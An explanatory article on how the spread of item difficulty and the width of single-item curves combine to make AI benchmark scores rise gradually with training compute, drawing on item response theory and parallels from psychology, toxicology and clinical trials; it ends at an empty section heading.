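# How the spread of item difficulty makes benchmark curves gradual

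## A benchmark score as an average over items

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI models to compare them and track progress over the years. Each question or task is an item, with its own mark. GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, has 198 items, and MMLU, a broad exam of academic and general knowledge, has 14,042 (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Lost in Benchmarks?*). The score on a leaderboard is usually the share of items that a model answers correctly.

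Language models tend to score higher the more computation their developers use to train them. On many benchmarks the score rises slowly, and going from a poor score to a good one takes several tenfold increases in computation. There are two possible reasons. Models may become able to solve each item rather suddenly, but at widely different amounts of computation for different items, or their chance of solving each item may itself rise slowly.

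### Training compute and the S-shaped curve

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. Researchers usually estimate it from the size of the model and of its training text. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) estimates it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it reads in training). This gives about $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 3.95 trillion tokens, and $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ for the paper's larger model, with 13.2 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens.

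Because these amounts differ by such large factors, researchers plot scores against the logarithm of compute. On this log-compute axis, multiplying compute by the same factor always covers the same distance. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, and a doubling is about 0.3 orders of magnitude.

The research institute Epoch AI drew such a plot for GPQA Diamond, with models released mostly in 2023 and 2024. The questions offer four choices, so blind guessing earns 25%. Below $10^{24}$ FLOP most models scored about that or worse, some because they failed to follow the format of the question. Above it, accuracy rose by around 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. Three models from Meta give an idea of the slope:

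| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Accuracy on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | $8.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 25% |
| Llama 3-70B | $7.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 38% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 51% |

A perfect score is 75 points above guessing. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, gaining the middle 60 of those points would take a 100,000-fold increase.

The models in the plot come from many developers and differ in more than compute. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 reached 43% with about $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 reached 33% with an estimated sixteen times as much. For MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of a set of competition math problems, Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* gives a slope of about 17 points for each tenfold increase in compute, with a much noisier trend. Most of this scatter disappears in a compute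 ladder, which is a set of models that one team trains by the same recipe at increasing levels of compute. Bhagia and colleagues built one from sixteen small models.

No score can climb at a constant pace for ever, since it starts at the guessing level and cannot pass 100%. The usual description is therefore the logistic curve, an S-shape with the formula

$$\sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

The S-curve is nearly flat at the bottom, steepest at its midpoint and nearly flat again at the top. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures over five orders of magnitude of compute. Overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, another large collection of tasks, rose fairly smoothly with compute, consistent with an S-curve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues,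 2026) fitted a saturating S-curve in log compute to the upper edge of models' scores.

It is less clear how well compute alone predicts a score. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from the size of a model and its data, their average error was more than 30 points. They cut it to about four by first predicting the model's loss, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, and then predicting accuracy from the loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), however, reports a simple law that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training FLOP.

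### The score as a mean of item probabilities

Let $x$ be the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and let $p_j(x)$ be the probability that a model with that much training solves item $j$. For a benchmark of $N$ items the expected score is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j(x)$$

The score from any one run scatters around this mean, because each item then counts as either right or wrong.

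A model that always picks its most likely next word often gives the same answer every time (Truong and Koyejo, 2025, *AI Measurement Science*), in which case its probability $p_j$ of answering correctly is 0 or 1. Evaluators get values in between by sampling the model's answers at random and calculating the fraction that are correct. For multiple-choice items, they can also use the probability the model assigns to the correct choice, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) does.

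Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, write the same average in another way. They place every item on a line from easy to hard and give it a weight of $1/N$ at its position. The score is then the average of the model's success rates along the line, weighted by the share of items at each point. A score therefore depends on the choice of items as well as on the model. Two models that do equally well on easy items but differ on hard ones will look almost tied on a benchmark of mostly easy items.

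The item curve is $p_j$ as a function of $x$, and the aggregate curve $S$ is the average of all the item curves. Multiple-choice items start from a guessing level $c$, and some items have a ceiling $d$ below 100% that even very able models do not exceed. The height of any curve therefore means its position between these two levels, $(p - c)/(d - c)$. Llama 3.1-405B scores 51% on GPQA Diamond, so its height is 35%, with a guessing level of 25% and a ceiling of 100%.

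The item threshold is the training compute at which an item curve reaches one half. The 10–90 width of a curve is the number of orders of magnitude of compute over which it rises from 10% to 90% of its range. The 10–90 width of an item curve is called the item width. A logistic curve $\sigma(k(x - m))$ with midpoint $m$ and steepness $k$ reaches 10% where $k(x - m) = -\ln 9$ and 90% where $k(x - m) = \ln 9$, so its 10–90 width is $2 \ln 9 / k$, or about $4.39/k$. The difficulty spread of a benchmark is how widely its item thresholds vary in log compute.

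### Two benchmarks of ten items

A hypothetical benchmark has ten step-shaped items. A model below an item's threshold never solves it, and a model above the threshold always does. The thresholds are spaced 0.4 orders of magnitude apart, from $10^{22.2}$ FLOP for the easiest item to $10^{25.8}$ FLOP for the hardest. The score rises ten points at each threshold. It reaches 10% at $10^{22.2}$ FLOP and 90% at $10^{25.4}$ FLOP, so its 10–90 width is 3.2 orders of magnitude, although each item has a width of zero.

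A second benchmark has ten identical items, so its difficulty spread is zero. Each item has its threshold at $10^{24}$ FLOP and a logistic curve with a 10–90 width of 3.2 orders of magnitude. The average of ten identical curves is the same curve, so the aggregate curve is also 3.2 orders of magnitude wide.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score, ten steps 0.4 apart | Score, ten identical gradual items |
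|---|---|---|
| $10^{22.0}$ | 0% | 6% |
| $10^{22.4}$ | 10% | 10% |
| $10^{23.2}$ | 30% | 25% |
| $10^{24.0}$ | 50% | 50% |
| $10^{24.8}$ | 70% | 75% |
| $10^{25.6}$ | 90% | 90% |
| $10^{26.0}$ | 100% | 94% |

The two scores differ by less than ten points at every level of compute, and much of that gap comes from the even spacing of the steps. The score on step-shaped items is the share of thresholds that lie below the model's compute, so a different spacing produces a different curve. If the ten thresholds sit where the logistic curve passes 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, the staircase stays within five points of the curve everywhere. With a hundred thresholds placed the same way, it stays within half a point, which is far less than the scatter in published plots.

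At $10^{24}$ FLOP a model scores 50% on both benchmarks, but its results on individual items differ. On the first benchmark, it solves five items on every attempt and never solves the other five. On the second, it solves each of the ten items on half of its attempts. When compute increases by a factor of 2.5 (0.4 orders of magnitude), one item on the first benchmark goes from never solved to always solved, and the results on the other nine do not change. On the second, the success rate on each of the ten items rises from 50% to 63%.

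Real benchmarks presumably lie somewhere between these extremes, but nobody can tell where from the aggregate curve alone. The spread share is the fraction of the curve's variance that comes from the spread of item difficulty, with the rest coming from the width of the individual items. It is 1 for the first benchmark and 0 for the second.

### Item response theory

School exam designers faced the same problem decades earlier, since an exam mark is also an average over questions of unequal difficulty. They addressed it with item response theory, a family of models that place test takers and questions on a common scale. The usual references are Lord's *A Theory of Test Scores* (1952), Rasch's 1960 book on intelligence and attainment tests, and a 1968 chapter by Birnbaum.

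The simplest version, the Rasch or one-parameter model, gives each test taker an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $b$. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P = \sigma(\theta - b)$$

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one logit above difficulty and falls to 27% when ability is one logit below. Each additional logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by $e$, about 2.7. Item response theorists call the graph of $P$ against $\theta$ the item characteristic curve. In the one-parameter model, these curves all have the same shape, with a 10–90 width of 4.39 logits, and differ only in their position along the ability axis.

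The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a$ for each item, the steepness of its curve on the ability scale:

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

For an item with discrimination $a$, the 10–90 width is $4.39/a$ logits. The chance of a correct answer rises from 10% to 90% over 2.2 logits of ability when the discrimination is 2, and over 8.8 logits when it is 0.5. The step-shaped items in the first example are the limit as $a$ goes to infinity.

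Truong and Koyejo recount an old dispute over whether a model should let discrimination vary between items. Rasch's followers hold that items of unequal discrimination do not measure a single thing and that testers should discard the ones that misfit. An advantage of their model is that the number of correct answers captures everything the responses reveal about a test taker's ability, regardless of which items were right. Others reply that real tests contain both steep and shallow items and that a model should describe them as they are. The second position is more useful for studying item widths, because Rasch's one-parameter model assumes that all items are equally wide on the ability scale.

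To apply the theory to AI, evaluators test models instead of pupils, record which model solves which item, and fit the abilities and item parameters together. Sun and colleagues did this for 25 benchmarks, most of them with 12 language models of 1.7 to 397 billion parameters and up to 32 attempts at each item. They did not use an item's failure rate as its difficulty, because an item looks harder if mostly weak models have tried it.

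### Putting log compute in the place of ability

Ability has no natural unit. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all predicted probabilities unchanged, and in the two-parameter model so does doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations. Analysts therefore set the scale by convention, for example by making the difficulties sum to zero. With that convention and a discrimination of 1, a model with an ability of 2.3 logits has a 91% chance of answering an item of average difficulty correctly. Sun and colleagues instead rescale each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1, so a distance of 0.1 is a tenth of the full range. Neither scale measures how much more training a model would need to move from one item to the next.

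Training compute does have a unit. If ability rises in a straight line with log compute, as Truong and colleagues observed in their data, one can write $\theta = \alpha x + \beta$, where $\alpha$ is the number of logits that a model gains per order of magnitude of compute. The two-parameter formula then becomes an item curve on the log-compute axis:

$$p_j(x) = \sigma\big(a_j(\alpha x + \beta - b_j)\big)$$

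The item's threshold is at $x = (b_j - \beta)/\alpha$, and its width is $4.39/(a_j \alpha)$ orders of magnitude. If, for example, ability grows by 2 logits per order of magnitude, an item with a discrimination of 1 has a width of 2.2 orders of magnitude, and two items whose difficulties differ by 4 logits have thresholds that differ by a factor of 100 in compute.

Since $\alpha$ divides both the distances between thresholds and the item widths, it cancels from their ratio. Item parameters fitted on the ability scale can therefore show which of the two sources is larger even when the models' compute is unknown, provided the straight line holds. Converting either source into a factor of compute requires $\alpha$. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are specific to a training recipe, and the gap between DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond gives some idea of how much two recipes can differ.

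## How single-item curves and difficulty spread add up to the total width

For a benchmark between the ten steps and the ten identical gradual items, we can calculate the share of the total width that comes from difficulty spread by treating each item's curve as a probability distribution. This works for any item curve that never falls as compute grows.

### Item curves as probability distributions

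A rising item curve starts at 0, ends at 1 and never goes down, like a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is at most $x$. We can therefore treat the curve of item $j$ as the cumulative distribution function of an imaginary random quantity $T_j$ on the log-compute axis. If the curve climbs from 40% to 50% between $10^{23.0}$ and $10^{23.2}$ FLOP, then $T_j$ falls in that interval with probability 0.10.

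$T_j$ always equals the threshold for a step-shaped item but varies for a gradual one, and its variance $v_j$ measures how spread out the item's rise is. The mean of $T_j$ is the item's midpoint $m_j$. For a symmetrical curve such as the logistic, $m_j$ is also the item's threshold, because the curve reaches one half there.

The aggregate curve is the average of all these distributions. It is the distribution of a quantity $T$ that one gets by picking an item at random and then drawing a value from that item's distribution. Statisticians call this a mixture. Since the average of $T_j^2$ is $v_j + m_j^2$, the variance of the mixture is

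$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}(v_j + m_j^2) - \bar m^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} v_j + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}(m_j - \bar m)^2$$

where $\bar m$ is the average midpoint. The variance of the aggregate curve is thus the mean variance of the item curves plus the variance of their midpoints. The spread share is the variance of the midpoints divided by the total.

In the ten-step benchmark, the thresholds have a variance of 1.32, and the item curves add nothing because each is a step. If each step became a logistic curve with a width of one order of magnitude, the item curves would add 0.17, bringing the total variance to 1.49. The spread of thresholds would account for 89% of that total.

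The two terms add up to the total even if difficulty and width are related, for example if hard items all have wide curves and easy items narrow ones. The formula does require all items to have the same guessing level and the same ceiling. Otherwise each item is weighted in proportion to its range, so an item that can only rise from 25% to 60% gets about a third of the weight of one that rises from 0 to 100%. The formula also does not apply to an item on which larger models do worse than smaller ones over some stretch of compute, because its curve is not a cumulative distribution.

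Machine-learning theorists use the same construction for curves that plot a learner's error against the number of training examples. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021), a review of these curves, distinguishes the curve for one problem from the "problem-average" curve, which is the mean over a distribution of problems. A benchmark curve is a problem-average curve with items in place of problems. The one-problem curve is itself an average over different training sets of the same size, and the curve for one benchmark item can also be an average. Suppose that several models differ only in their random starting points, and that each starts to solve an item suddenly, at a slightly different level of training compute. The item's probability of success, averaged over the models, then rises gradually with compute.

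### Squared widths add

Readers of a plot see widths, and the relation between width and variance depends on the shape of the curve:

| Shape of the curve | Variance | 10–90 width | Width in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with standard deviation $s$ | $s^2$ | $2.56\,s$ | 2.56 |
| Logistic, $\sigma((x-m)/s)$ | $3.29\,s^2$ | $4.39\,s$ | 2.42 |
| Straight line over a range $R$ | $0.083\,R^2$ | $0.8\,R$ | 2.77 |

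The scale $s$ of the logistic curve is the reciprocal of its steepness $k$, so the width of $4.39\,s$ is the earlier $4.39/k$. The constant 3.29 is $\pi^2/3$. It comes from writing the logistic density as a series in $e^{-u}$ and integrating term by term:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} u^2\,\frac{e^{-u}}{(1+e^{-u})^2}\,du = 4\left(1 - \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} - \frac{1}{16} + \dots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{3}$$

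The arithmetic is simplest if the item curves are normal, all with standard deviation $s$, and the midpoints follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$. Then $T$ is the sum of two independent normal quantities. Such a sum is itself normal, with variance $s^2 + \tau^2$. All the widths are the same multiple, 2.56, of their standard deviations, so the squares of the widths add:

$$W^2 = w^2 + D^2$$

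When the item curves and the distribution of thresholds are both normal, $W^2 = w^2 + D^2$, where $W$ is the width of the aggregate curve, $w$ is the width of each item's curve, and $D$ is the width the aggregate curve would have if every item's curve were a step at its current threshold. Replacing the normal item curves with logistic ones of the same width changes $W$ by only a few hundredths of an order of magnitude, as long as the thresholds stay normal.

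Item response theory gives the same quantity from fitted item parameters. On the ability scale, an item with discrimination $a_j$ has a variance of $3.29/a_j^2$, so

$$\text{spread share} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(b)}{\mathrm{Var}(b) + 3.29 \times \text{mean of } 1/a_j^2}$$

If item difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 logits and every item has a discrimination of 1, the spread of difficulty accounts for 4/(4 + 3.29), or 55%, of the total variance. If half of the items instead have a discrimination of 2 and the other half 0.5, the share falls to 36%. An item's variance grows with the square of its width, so the shallow items add far more variance than the steep ones remove. The typical discrimination is still 1, so reporting only that value would hide the difference.

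### A benchmark four orders of magnitude wide

Suppose a benchmark's score takes four orders of magnitude of compute to rise from 10% to 90% of its range, and that the item curves and the thresholds are both normal. The table shows what follows from three possible item widths.

| Item width | Total width if every item were a step | Total width if all items were equally hard | Spread share |
|---|---|---|---|
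| 1 | 3.87 | 1 | 94% |
| 2 | 3.46 | 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 2.65 | 3 | 44% |

With an item width of 1, the squared total of 16 splits into 1 for the items and 15 for the spread. The square root of 15 is 3.87, so making every item a perfect step would narrow the benchmark's curve only from 4 to 3.87, while making all items equally hard would narrow it to 1. The thresholds in this benchmark have a standard deviation of about 1.5 orders of magnitude, so the middle two thirds of the items cover a thousandfold range of compute. If the item width were 3, that range would be about a hundredfold.

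An item width of a quarter of the total accounts for a sixteenth of the variance, because variance scales with the square of width. Item width and difficulty spread contribute equally when the item width is 2.83, or 71% of the total.

For the same reason, changing the width of narrow items has little effect on the total width. If the spread stays the same and the item width doubles from 1 to 2, the total rises from 4 to 4.36. If the item width instead halves from 1 to 0.5, the total falls to 3.91.

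The variance of the benchmark curve can be divided between the single-item curves and the difficulty spread, but its width cannot. In the benchmark with an item width of 1, the component widths are 1 and 3.87, which add up to 4.87, more than the total width of 4. Removing the sources one at a time does not solve this, because the result depends on the order. Turning the items into steps first reduces the width by 0.13, leaving 3.87 for the spread. Making the items equally hard first reduces it by 3, leaving 1 for the items. Gradual items would then account for either 0.13 or 1 order of magnitude of the same curve. In squared widths, the items account for 1 and the spread for 15 in either order.

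A spread share of 94% therefore means that the variance would shrink by 94% if all the items had the same threshold, not that the spread accounts for 94% of the width.

### Clusters and stragglers

Squared widths add exactly for normal curves. Real thresholds may not follow a normal distribution, particularly if the test combines questions from several sources. The variance formula still holds in that case, but the curve can look quite different.

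The table gives scores for a hypothetical benchmark in which half of the items have their threshold at $10^{22.5}$ FLOP and the other half at $10^{25.5}$, three orders of magnitude higher. It shows narrow and wide logistic items separately, and the scores exclude guessing.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score, item width 0.5 | Score, item width 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{22.0}$ | 1% | 16% |
| $10^{22.5}$ | 25% | 26% |
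| $10^{23.0}$ | 49% | 35% |
| $10^{24.0}$ | 50% | 50% |
| $10^{25.0}$ | 51% | 65% |
| $10^{25.5}$ | 75% | 74% |
| $10^{26.0}$ | 99% | 84% |

With narrow items, the score jumps to about 50% and stays there while compute grows a hundredfold, because models have mastered the easy cluster but are still far below the hard one. Their ability could be growing steadily during this plateau, but the benchmark has no items of intermediate difficulty to measure it, so the flat score could be mistaken for a halt in progress. With wide items, the plateau disappears, and the score in the middle climbs 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, only slightly less than the 19 points near the clusters.

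The narrow-item benchmark has a spread share of 98% and a standard deviation of 1.51 orders of magnitude. A normal curve with that standard deviation would have a 10–90 width of 3.9 orders of magnitude. The actual width is 3.3, because both clusters sit close to the edges of the distribution, with no tails beyond them.

A few very hard items cause the opposite problem. If 95 items have thresholds at $10^{24}$ FLOP and five have thresholds at $10^{29}$, all with an item width of 1, the aggregate curve has a 10–90 width of 1.14, against 1.00 without the five hard items. Those five items raise the variance of the midpoints from zero to 1.19 and the spread share from 0 to 87%. Applying the normal rule to the widths instead would give a share of $1 - (1/1.14)^2$, or about 24%.

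Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The variance covers the whole climb to 100%, while the 10–90 width leaves out the last tenth. This difference matters in practice when some items are unsolved, because those items have no measured threshold. An analyst who includes them has to assume where their thresholds lie, and the share attributed to difficulty spread depends heavily on that assumption.

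### Why the aggregate curve cannot reveal the split

In the normal case, the three benchmarks with item widths of 1, 2 and 3 have exactly the same aggregate curve. A more general construction shows that benchmarks with different item widths can share any aggregate curve with a finite variance.

Let $G$ be the aggregate curve, on the scale from 0 to 1, and let $V$ be its variance. Choose any number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Now build a large benchmark from two groups of items:

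- A fraction $\lambda$ of the items are steps. Their thresholds are placed so that, at every $x$, a share $G(x)$ of them lies below $x$.
- The remaining fraction $1-\lambda$ are identical gradual items, each with the item curve $G$.

At compute level $x$, the model solves a share $G(x)$ of the steps, and it solves each gradual item with probability $G(x)$. The score is therefore

$$\lambda\,G(x) + (1-\lambda)\,G(x) = G(x)$$

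Each step has zero variance and each gradual item has variance $V$, so the mean item variance is $(1-\lambda)V$. The remaining $\lambda V$ comes from the spread of the midpoints, so the spread share is $\lambda$. Because $\lambda$ can take any value from 0 to 1, the same aggregate curve is compatible with every spread share in that range. With a finite number of items, the steps form a staircase that follows $G$ closely when there are many of them.

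Measuring the score more precisely does not help distinguish the benchmarks in this construction, because their expected scores are the same everywhere. The aggregate curve does limit the mean item variance, which cannot exceed the variance of the total, so a benchmark with a very steep aggregate curve must have steep items with similar thresholds. A gradual curve does not determine how steep the items are or how far apart their thresholds lie.

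One way around the proof is to assume that all item curves are logistic with the same width and that the thresholds are normally distributed. A benchmark dominated by the spread of its thresholds then has a normal aggregate curve, and one without any spread has a logistic curve, so the shape would indicate how much of the width comes from the spread. But a normal and a logistic curve that agree at the 10%, 50% and 90% points differ by at most about 1.1 percentage points. On a test the size of GPQA Diamond, one attempt at each item gives a score with a standard error of up to 3.6 percentage points, before counting any differences between training recipes. The standard error falls to about 0.4 percentage points on a test as large as MMLU, but the conclusion would still depend entirely on the assumed shapes, which the aggregate curve cannot confirm.

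To separate the sources, researchers need results for individual items, for example from a compute ladder or from repeated attempts by the same model.

### Group learning curves in psychology

Psychologists ran into this problem when they averaged over learners instead of test items. A learning curve plots performance against practice. The curve for a group is typically smooth, but that doesn't mean each member learned smoothly.

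Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, trace the objection back to Krechevsky, who wrote in the 1930s that only the study of individual animals gives valid information about behavior. Estes took it up in 1956, arguing that infinitely many different individual curves can produce the same mean curve, so averaged data generally cannot determine the form of the individual curves (summarized in Smith and Ell, 2015, *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*). The proof above shows the same result for items instead of learners.

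In a simulation by Smith and Ell, 50 participants sort pictures into two categories over 100 blocks of six trials. Each participant guesses, with about 50% accuracy, until discovering the rule, then answers almost perfectly. The block in which they discover it follows a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 32. The group's average accuracy rises gradually over the whole experiment. By the normal rule, its 10–90 width should be about 2.56 × 32, or 82 blocks, although each participant makes the jump within one block.

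As a remedy, they recommend the backward learning curve, which they credit to Hayes. The researcher finds the block in which each participant first reaches a fixed standard, here 83% correct over a long run, and calls it block 0 for that participant. The researcher then averages across participants forwards and backwards from block 0. This removes the differences in timing, so the sudden jump appears in the average. The equivalent for a benchmark is to shift every item curve so that its midpoint is at zero, then average the shifted curves. The variance of the averaged curve is the mean item variance, with no contribution from difficulty spread.

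When Smith and Ell applied the method to real people learning a simple rule, accuracy jumped by 40 percentage points between two successive blocks in one experiment and by 38 points in another. Average accuracy was about 55% before people reached the standard and about 96% after. Lining people up by their own success could have exaggerated the jump, since a good block just before block 0 would have counted as part of the successful run. To check this, Smith and Ell simulated 676 combinations of accuracy before and after the jump, with 10,000 repetitions of each, and found that hardly any of the observed jump was an artifact. Their conclusion covers only tasks with a simple rule to discover.

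Animals often learn abruptly too. In 2004, Gallistel and colleagues looked at individual learning curves for pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice in several common conditioning and maze-learning experiments. Many animals went from untrained to well-trained performance in something like a step, and averaging produced the smooth group curves. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes a similar pattern in people who practiced four different tasks. A smooth power law fitted the averages very well, but a smooth curve best described only 14% to 22% of individual participants, and the others showed step changes.

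Averaging smooth individual curves can also produce a curve with a different mathematical form. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* cites an analysis by Heathcote and colleagues of 475 subjects in 24 experiments on skill learning. An exponential function described more than 80% of the individual cases better than a power function did, but averaging created a bias towards the power function. This happens because people learn at different rates. If the rate $r$ in the curve $e^{-rt}$ varies between learners according to a gamma distribution, a common model for positive quantities, the mean curve is exactly a power function, $(1 + t/c)^{-q}$, where $c$ and $q$ depend on the distribution. The analysis compared two smooth functions, so it gives little evidence about how many of these subjects learned in steps.

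Averaging can hide a sudden change even in a single learner. Moore and Kuchibhotla point out that researchers commonly average an animal's performance over a whole training session, which blurs any rapid improvement within it. Compute ladders also have limited resolution. If each model has ten times the compute of the one below it, an item that goes from never solved to always solved between two neighboring models could have a width of anything from zero to about one order of magnitude.

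The shape of an average curve also depends on whether one averages error rates or difficulty levels. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* describes five participants whose error rates rise with problem difficulty at the same pace but from different starting points. Averaging their error rates at each level of difficulty produces a curve that looks like none of the five. When curves are parallel, as these are, averaging the difficulty levels at which participants reach a given error rate recovers their common shape.

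### Individual tolerance and chance death in toxicology

Toxicologists face a similar problem when they expose groups of animals to a chemical and record the share that dies at each concentration. The share rises gradually with concentration, which may be because the animals have different limits and each dies once the concentration exceeds its own, or because all the animals are equally sensitive and chance decides which of them die.

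The standard framework is the General Unified Threshold model of Survival (GUTS). *The application and limitations of exposure multiplication factors in sublethal effect modelling* describes the full version, in which an animal takes up the chemical and the concentration inside its body causes damage, which the body can repair. Each animal has a damage threshold, above which its risk of dying grows in proportion to the excess damage. The full model therefore includes both a spread of thresholds and chance.

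Regulators usually work with reduced versions that keep only one of the two. In the "individual tolerance" version, thresholds vary between animals, and an animal dies as soon as the damage exceeds its threshold. In the "stochastic death" version, all animals have the same threshold, and above it they die at random at some rate. *Evaluation of the risks for animal health*, a European Food Safety Authority assessment of a contaminant in feed for honey bees, calls these the extreme cases of the framework. They correspond, respectively, to the benchmark of steps and the benchmark of identical gradual items. The correspondence is close because the thresholds in the tolerance version usually follow a log-logistic distribution. Their logarithms are then logistic, so a population of animals that each respond like a step gives an exactly logistic curve on a log-dose axis.

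The question was open for a long time partly because every group of researchers built its own survival model. EFSA's 2018 *Scientific Opinion on the state of the art* describes these earlier models as partly redundant and partly in conflict, and credits GUTS with bringing almost all of them into one mathematical framework. The framework did not settle the choice between chance and tolerance, and *Modelling survival* still lists whether to view death as stochastic or deterministic among the choices a modeler has to make.

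Stochastic death and individual tolerance can predict the same number of deaths in a first exposure but different numbers in a second. Another EFSA document, *Scientific Opinion on the state of the science on pesticide risk assessment*, on amphibians and reptiles, shows how to calculate the daily risk under stochastic death. If a concentration kills 80% of the animals in seven days, the daily probability of death $p$ satisfies $0.2 = (1-p)^7$, which gives about 20.5%. A second week at the same concentration would kill 80% of the survivors and leave 4% of the original group. Under individual tolerance, the first week's survivors have thresholds above that concentration, so a second week would kill none of them and leave 20% of the original group, provided the damage does not keep building up.

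The EFSA opinion concludes that multiple exposures are more likely to wipe out a whole population under stochastic death, while more animals die at low concentrations under individual tolerance. This is because thresholds vary under individual tolerance, so the most sensitive animals die at doses that would be harmless if every animal had the same threshold. The opinion also notes a weakness in both assumptions: they treat an animal's sensitivity as unchanged after it survives an exposure. A weakened survivor might die in the second week even if its original threshold was high.

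Neither stochastic death nor individual tolerance has been shown to fit better in general, and *Comparison of visual assessment and quantitative goodness-of-fit metrics on GUTS model fits* (2025) still fitted both versions to each of 14 survival datasets. *Deltamethrin-Induced Respiratory and Behavioral Effects and Adverse Outcome Pathways (AOP)* found that stochastic death fitted better for Mozambique tilapia, a fish, exposed to the insecticide deltamethrin. Stochastic death scored 249.03 on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better, and individual tolerance scored 271.46. The gap is large, but it concerns one species and one chemical, and both versions predicted survival inaccurately at several concentrations.

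### Random changepoints in clinical trials

Statisticians who analyze clinical trials recently described the problem in almost the same terms as the formula for squared widths. In *Population-average trajectories and slopes in smooth random changepoint mixed models*, Burger, van der Merwe and Lesaffre (2026) study measurements that change quickly at first and slowly later, such as the amount of HIV in the blood after treatment begins. Each patient moves from the fast phase to the slow one at a time called the changepoint, and the move may be abrupt or gradual.

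In their model, a patient's rate of change passes from its early to its late value along a normal curve with sharpness $\kappa$, so its 10–90 width is $2.56/\kappa$. If the changepoints of the patients follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average rate of change of the group passes from early to late along a normal curve whose standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{\kappa^2}}$$

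This is the result for normal items, with $\sigma$ for the difficulty spread and $1/\kappa$ for the item curves. When $\kappa$ goes to infinity, each patient's changepoint is abrupt, but the group's transition is still smooth. Burger and colleagues therefore warn against treating the curve of a "typical" patient, with average values for every parameter, as the group's average curve. The same warning applies to benchmarks, because an item of average difficulty has a steeper curve than the whole benchmark whenever the thresholds vary.

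They tested the model on 361 measurements from 46 patients in an early trial of combination HIV therapy. The patients had a median of eight measurements each, enough to compare an abrupt and a gradual transition within the same person. The gradual version predicted held-out measurements better, scoring 21.1 higher on the log scale, with a standard error of 7.0.

The fitted values also give a rough estimate of how much each source contributes. At the center of the fitted distribution of sharpness, $\kappa$ is about 3.6 per month, which gives a single patient's transition a width of 0.71 months. The changepoints have a fitted standard deviation of 0.093 months, which by itself would give the group a width of only 0.24 months. The share due to timing is about 10%, so most of the gradual change in the group comes from gradual change within patients. Sharpness varied a great deal between patients,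 and timing would account for a larger share among those with sharper transitions.

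## What makes the curve of a single item steep or gradual

In the HIV trial, most of the gradual change happened within each patient. The curve of a single benchmark item can also be gradual because of chance during an attempt, chance during training, and slow improvement with compute.

### Attempts, training runs and slow improvement

Suppose a team trains ten models by one recipe with $10^{24}$ FLOP each. The models differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting values and the order of its training data. Each model tries the same item ten times, and 50 of the 100 attempts succeed. Every model might solve the item on about five of its ten attempts, or five models might solve it every time and the other five never, in which case the seed determined the outcome before the first attempt. In both cases, the item curve passes through 50% at $10^{24}$ FLOP.

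A mixed result at one level of compute is little evidence of the item's width. If the success rate is 5% at half that compute and 95% at double, the curve is still steep. The curve is gradual when the success rate stays at middling values over an order of magnitude of compute or more.

There is good evidence that random seeds matter, at least in small models. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained to add numbers and tested on longer inputs than those in training. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that generalized well and a group that did poorly. Training one model per size could therefore produce a smooth curve with one seed and a sudden jump with another. The jump appeared when a run did poorly at one size and a run at the next larger size did well.

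*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends this to language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Certain abilities appeared abruptly, at a random point in training, when the model learned the attention patterns the task needs (which earlier words to draw on). Earlier work had found that larger models are more likely to learn to solve such tasks. The largest of these models is about thirty times smaller than the larger model of Bhagia and colleagues, so it is unclear whether hard items for today's models behave the same way.

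The variance formula for benchmarks also applies to a single item, with training runs in place of items. If performance on the item jumps in every run, the width of the item's curve comes entirely from differences in when the jumps happen.

### One fixed answer per model

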